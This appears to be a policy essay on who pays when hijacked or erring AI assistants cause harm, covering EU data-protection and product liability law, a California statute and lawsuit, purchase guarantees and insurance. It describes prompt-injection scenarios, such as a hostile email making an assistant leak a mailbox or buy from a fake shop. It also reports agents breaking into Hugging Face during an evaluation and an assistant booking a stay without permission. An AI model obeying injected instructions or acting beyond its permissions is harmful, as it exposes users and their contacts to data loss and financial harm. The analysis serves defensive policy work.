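### A leaked mailbox

Suppose a hostile email gets an assistant to send a stranger's website a copy of its user's mailbox, including a friend's letter about a medical diagnosis. No charge appears on anyone's bank or card statement, so the victims may never find out.

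If an AI assistant leaks a user's emails with a friend in breach of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both people can claim compensation from the company responsible for any harm, including distress. The friend never accepted any terms that limit the maker's liability. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, so a private user would normally owe the friend nothing under it, but it probably would apply to the assistant's maker. If an employer supplied the assistant, the employer would usually be the first to answer for the leak. The mail provider is less likely to be liable, since it released the messages to an assistant with a valid token.

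In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. This burden of proof helps victims considerably, because an AI assistant's maker has most of the evidence. The maker might defend itself with good results from independent attack tests, but would have much more trouble if it had ignored a published flaw. The court also held that fear of data misuse can count as damage.

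The damages are small, though. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control over personal data alone. A leaked mailbox that gave 200 people claims of that size would cost the assistant's maker €20,000 if everyone claimed, but only €400 if 2% did.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. California lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, when a business's poor security leads to the theft of certain kinds of data. These include medical information and account passwords, but not ordinary correspondence. A user's contract may also make compensation harder to get. Stripe, for example, requires US users to settle disputes individually through arbitration, and disclaims responsibility for what an agent does with financial data after Stripe shares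 it.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU should have another way to claim compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive requires member states to hold manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The old rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The new German law explicitly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

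Several parts of the directive apply well to hijacked assistants. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. Courts should also consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes a user makes through lack of concentration, which fairly describes approving an assistant's action by reflex. The directive covers free products if a business supplies them, so Meta could not avoid liability by offering Muse for free. The maker also cannot reduce what it owes the victim on the grounds that a criminal exploited the defect.

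The directive is much less useful when it comes to the kinds of damage it covers.

| What a hijacked assistant does | Whether the directive covers the loss |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| Deletes photos the user can download again for free | Usually not, because the user has lost nothing of value |
| Deletes files the user needs for work | No, even if the user also uses them privately |
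| Turns off the heating, so that pipes freeze and flood the house | Yes, as damage to property |
| Copies the mailbox to a stranger | No |
| Leaks a secret, causing a medically certified psychological injury | Possibly, as personal injury |
| Spends money at a fake shop | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The Council of the EU distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data and leaves leaks to data-protection law. The EU's product liability directive therefore covers deletion, but not the data theft described by Willison's lethal trifecta, which leaves out deletion. A maker could reduce its liability under the directive by backing up everything its assistant changes, without limiting what the assistant sends. Companies can't claim under the directive because it compensates only natural persons, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

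Covered claims should become easier to prove. Courts can order makers to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption easier to obtain, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In most countries, makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. This defence looks weak for prompt injection in general, because researchers have discussed it publicly since 2022.

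Courts will still have to decide how much resistance to attack the public may expect. A judge might reasonably consider GPT-6 Astra safe enough, given its results in OpenAI's tests. The release of a more resistant model does not by itself make an older one defective. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements apply, they should help courts set the standard.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption may protect the volunteers behind OpenClaw, but not a company that sells a product based on it. Software supplied in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to a chart by the privacy association IAPP (2024).

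The new rules apply to products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December. Dots reached Europe about a week before that, so OpenAI might argue that the old rules cover it until the company changes it substantially. It isn't obvious how a cut-off date designed for objects should apply to a cloud service that changes every few weeks.

Member states also have to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts and seven that had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. At least four countries have therefore finished, and others may have done so during the autumn.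 Where a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

Another EU proposal, the AI liability directive, might have helped with leaks and financial losses. It would have made fault easier to prove for any kind of damage that national law recognises. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a new liability law in October 2026. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and gives victims no right to compensation.

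### California's law and lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law creates no new right to compensation, so victims must still rely on existing law, such as the rule, cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that people must answer for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

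The law changes little when an attacker hijacks an assistant, because the maker would blame the attacker rather than the assistant's autonomy. It would matter more when an assistant makes a mistake with no attacker involved, such as the Airbnb stay that Muse reportedly booked without permission. The law also applies to people who use AI, so someone whose assistant forwards a friend's letter to the wrong person can't defend a lawsuit by saying the assistant did it on its own.

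On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The agents weren't working for a consumer, so a judgment would not settle who pays when a personal agent leaks a user's email. But if the court takes a broad view of what a developer should foresee, makers of personal agents would find it harder to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable, especially when they publish attack success rates themselves. A state can also sue without waiting for thousands of people to notice small losses.

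After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a liability framework. According to Stanciuc, it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It wouldn't obviously help someone whose assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email.

### Purchase guarantees

Meta advertises Muse as the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. These offer free cover for damaged or lost items and price drops, no-fee returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), outside insurers provide the cover and only US residents qualify. Stripe doesn't have to pay if the insurer refuses, and can end the programme at any time. Muse purchases have separate coverage terms.

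None of the protections Meta lists is meant for an agent deceived by an attacker, though some might still help. If an attacker got Muse to order the wrong headphones from a real shop, the user might be able to return them. If the order went to a fake shop, cover for lost items seems unlikely to apply, because eligibility depends partly on the merchant. None of the protections would compensate anyone for a leaked mailbox.

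Stripe modelled the programme on the benefits banks usually offer with credit cards. The programme makes shopping through an agent feel as safe as shopping with a good card, and it may be as safe when a parcel arrives damaged. But a buyer could easily misread "purchase protection" as covering the agent's own mistakes.

A seller could more usefully promise to refund any purchase caused by an outsider's hidden instructions. Meta says Muse keeps a complete record of its actions, which would help Meta check claims. If one user in 10,000 lost $400 this way each year, refunds would cost four cents per user per year. If one in 100 did, they would cost $4. The guarantee would therefore cost a maker with strong defences much less than one with weak defences, so buyers could treat the offer as evidence of security that they can't easily test for themselves.

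### Insurers' exclusions and policies for agents

A company that may have to pay for an agent's mistakes will want insurance, but some insurers have been reducing their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy. AIG, whose subsidiary insures physical goods bought through Link, also sought regulators' permission to use AI exclusions, though it told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had no plans to use them. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at insurance brokers, warns that the new liability law may leave gaps in companies' existing policies.

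Insurers worry partly that many AI losses will happen at the same time. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, their insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they all use the same model, and a single flaw would cause losses at every company, the average may still be ten, but the insurer would then face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other.

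Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers companies' losses when an AI system performs badly. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard designed to support insurance for AI agents. It covers subjects such as data protection, resistance to attack and limits on the tools an agent can use. Certified companies must repeat technical tests at least quarterly, which suits the pace of model releases much better than a label that lasts three years. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was among the first companies to get insurance through the standard.

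A company can meet AIUC-1 and still sell an assistant that combines private data access with outbound action, provided it has suitable controls. These insurance policies are for businesses. They may cover customers' claims against the company, but they don't give customers any new right to claim.

No insurer appears to have published a premium that depends on an agent's permissions. Underwriters may ask about permissions privately, and results from tests like AIUC-1's could affect the terms they offer. The information needed for such pricing often exists. Axios reports, for example, that Muse's permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time.

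Suppose a company's assistant has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $2 million leak, which is an expected annual loss of $10,000. If an outbound allow-list reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $2,000, and an insurer could offer a discount of up to $8,000. The company would refuse the allow-list only if unrestricted sending was worth more to it than the discount. Its choice would be much better evidence of demand for restraint than a survey answer.

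Cyber insurance offers a partial precedent. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require a second login step before they would cover a company. By then, they had paid enough claims to have some idea which precautions mattered. Insurers have far fewer claims involving AI agents, and even a loss as large as the Binance theft may not help them set prices if they can't tell how much of it the AI tool caused.

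Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI work to become a valuable business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They also want liability rules that make companies account for rare but very large losses, so that reckless competitors can't undercut careful ones. For harm to third parties, the liability rules have to come first, because a company has little reason to insure against a loss it will never have to pay.

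### How much of the harm sellers would count

Liability can make a seller account for harm that buyers ignore, including harm to the buyers' contacts. It also adapts as defences improve, because a seller that pays for the harm has a reason to remove an ability only while it causes more harm than it is worth. A fixed permission rule, by contrast, stays in place until somebody changes it.

A seller will count only the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose victims notice 30% of mailbox thefts, trace half of those to the assistant, file claims in 10% of the traced cases and win half of the claims. The seller expects to pay for 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.75%, of the harm. To make up for the harm that goes uncompensated, courts would have to award about 133 times the loss in each successful case, which they are very unlikely to do.

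Raising each of these shares would be more realistic. Breach notices help people discover a theft, and independent logs help them trace it. Collective lawsuits make small claims worth bringing, and requiring the company to prove its security was adequate helps people win. If all four shares rose to 80%, the seller would expect to pay for about 41% of the harm. Liability should work better for wrongful purchases than for stolen mail. People see the charge on a statement and know how much they lost, so some of the shares are probably high already.

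Heavy liability could also favour large firms. A $20 million judgment would barely affect Meta but would bankrupt most start-ups. The threat of bankruptcy doesn't necessarily make start-ups more careful, since a company with $1 million can't lose more than $1 million, however much harm it causes. Compulsory insurance would address that problem, but small firms would have to pay for a risk that insurers can't yet price well, while the largest companies could cover their own losses.

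Fear of lawsuits might also delay useful products, or lead sellers to add approval prompts mainly for legal protection. Little evidence yet shows how large these effects would be. Reporters didn't attribute Dots' late arrival in Europe to product liability.

For purchases, lawmakers could avoid many of these problems with a rule like the one for stolen credit cards. A payment induced by an attacker would count as unauthorised even if the user clicked "approve". The user would bear at most $50 of the loss, and the wallet company and the assistant's maker would divide the rest by contract. Those companies can judge better than the user whether a stronger model, a spending limit or a list of approved shops would prevent losses most cheaply. The $50 would still give users some reason to read the approval prompt. Anderson's comparison of cash machine disputes offers some support for putting the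 burden on companies.

Damages for leaks are harder to set because nobody can say what a copied letter is worth. A fixed payment to each person affected, like the one in California law, avoids the need to value each leak. Lawmakers could set a lower payment for makers that ship their assistants with an outbound allow-list switched on, which would give sellers a financial reason to include one even if buyers never asked for it.
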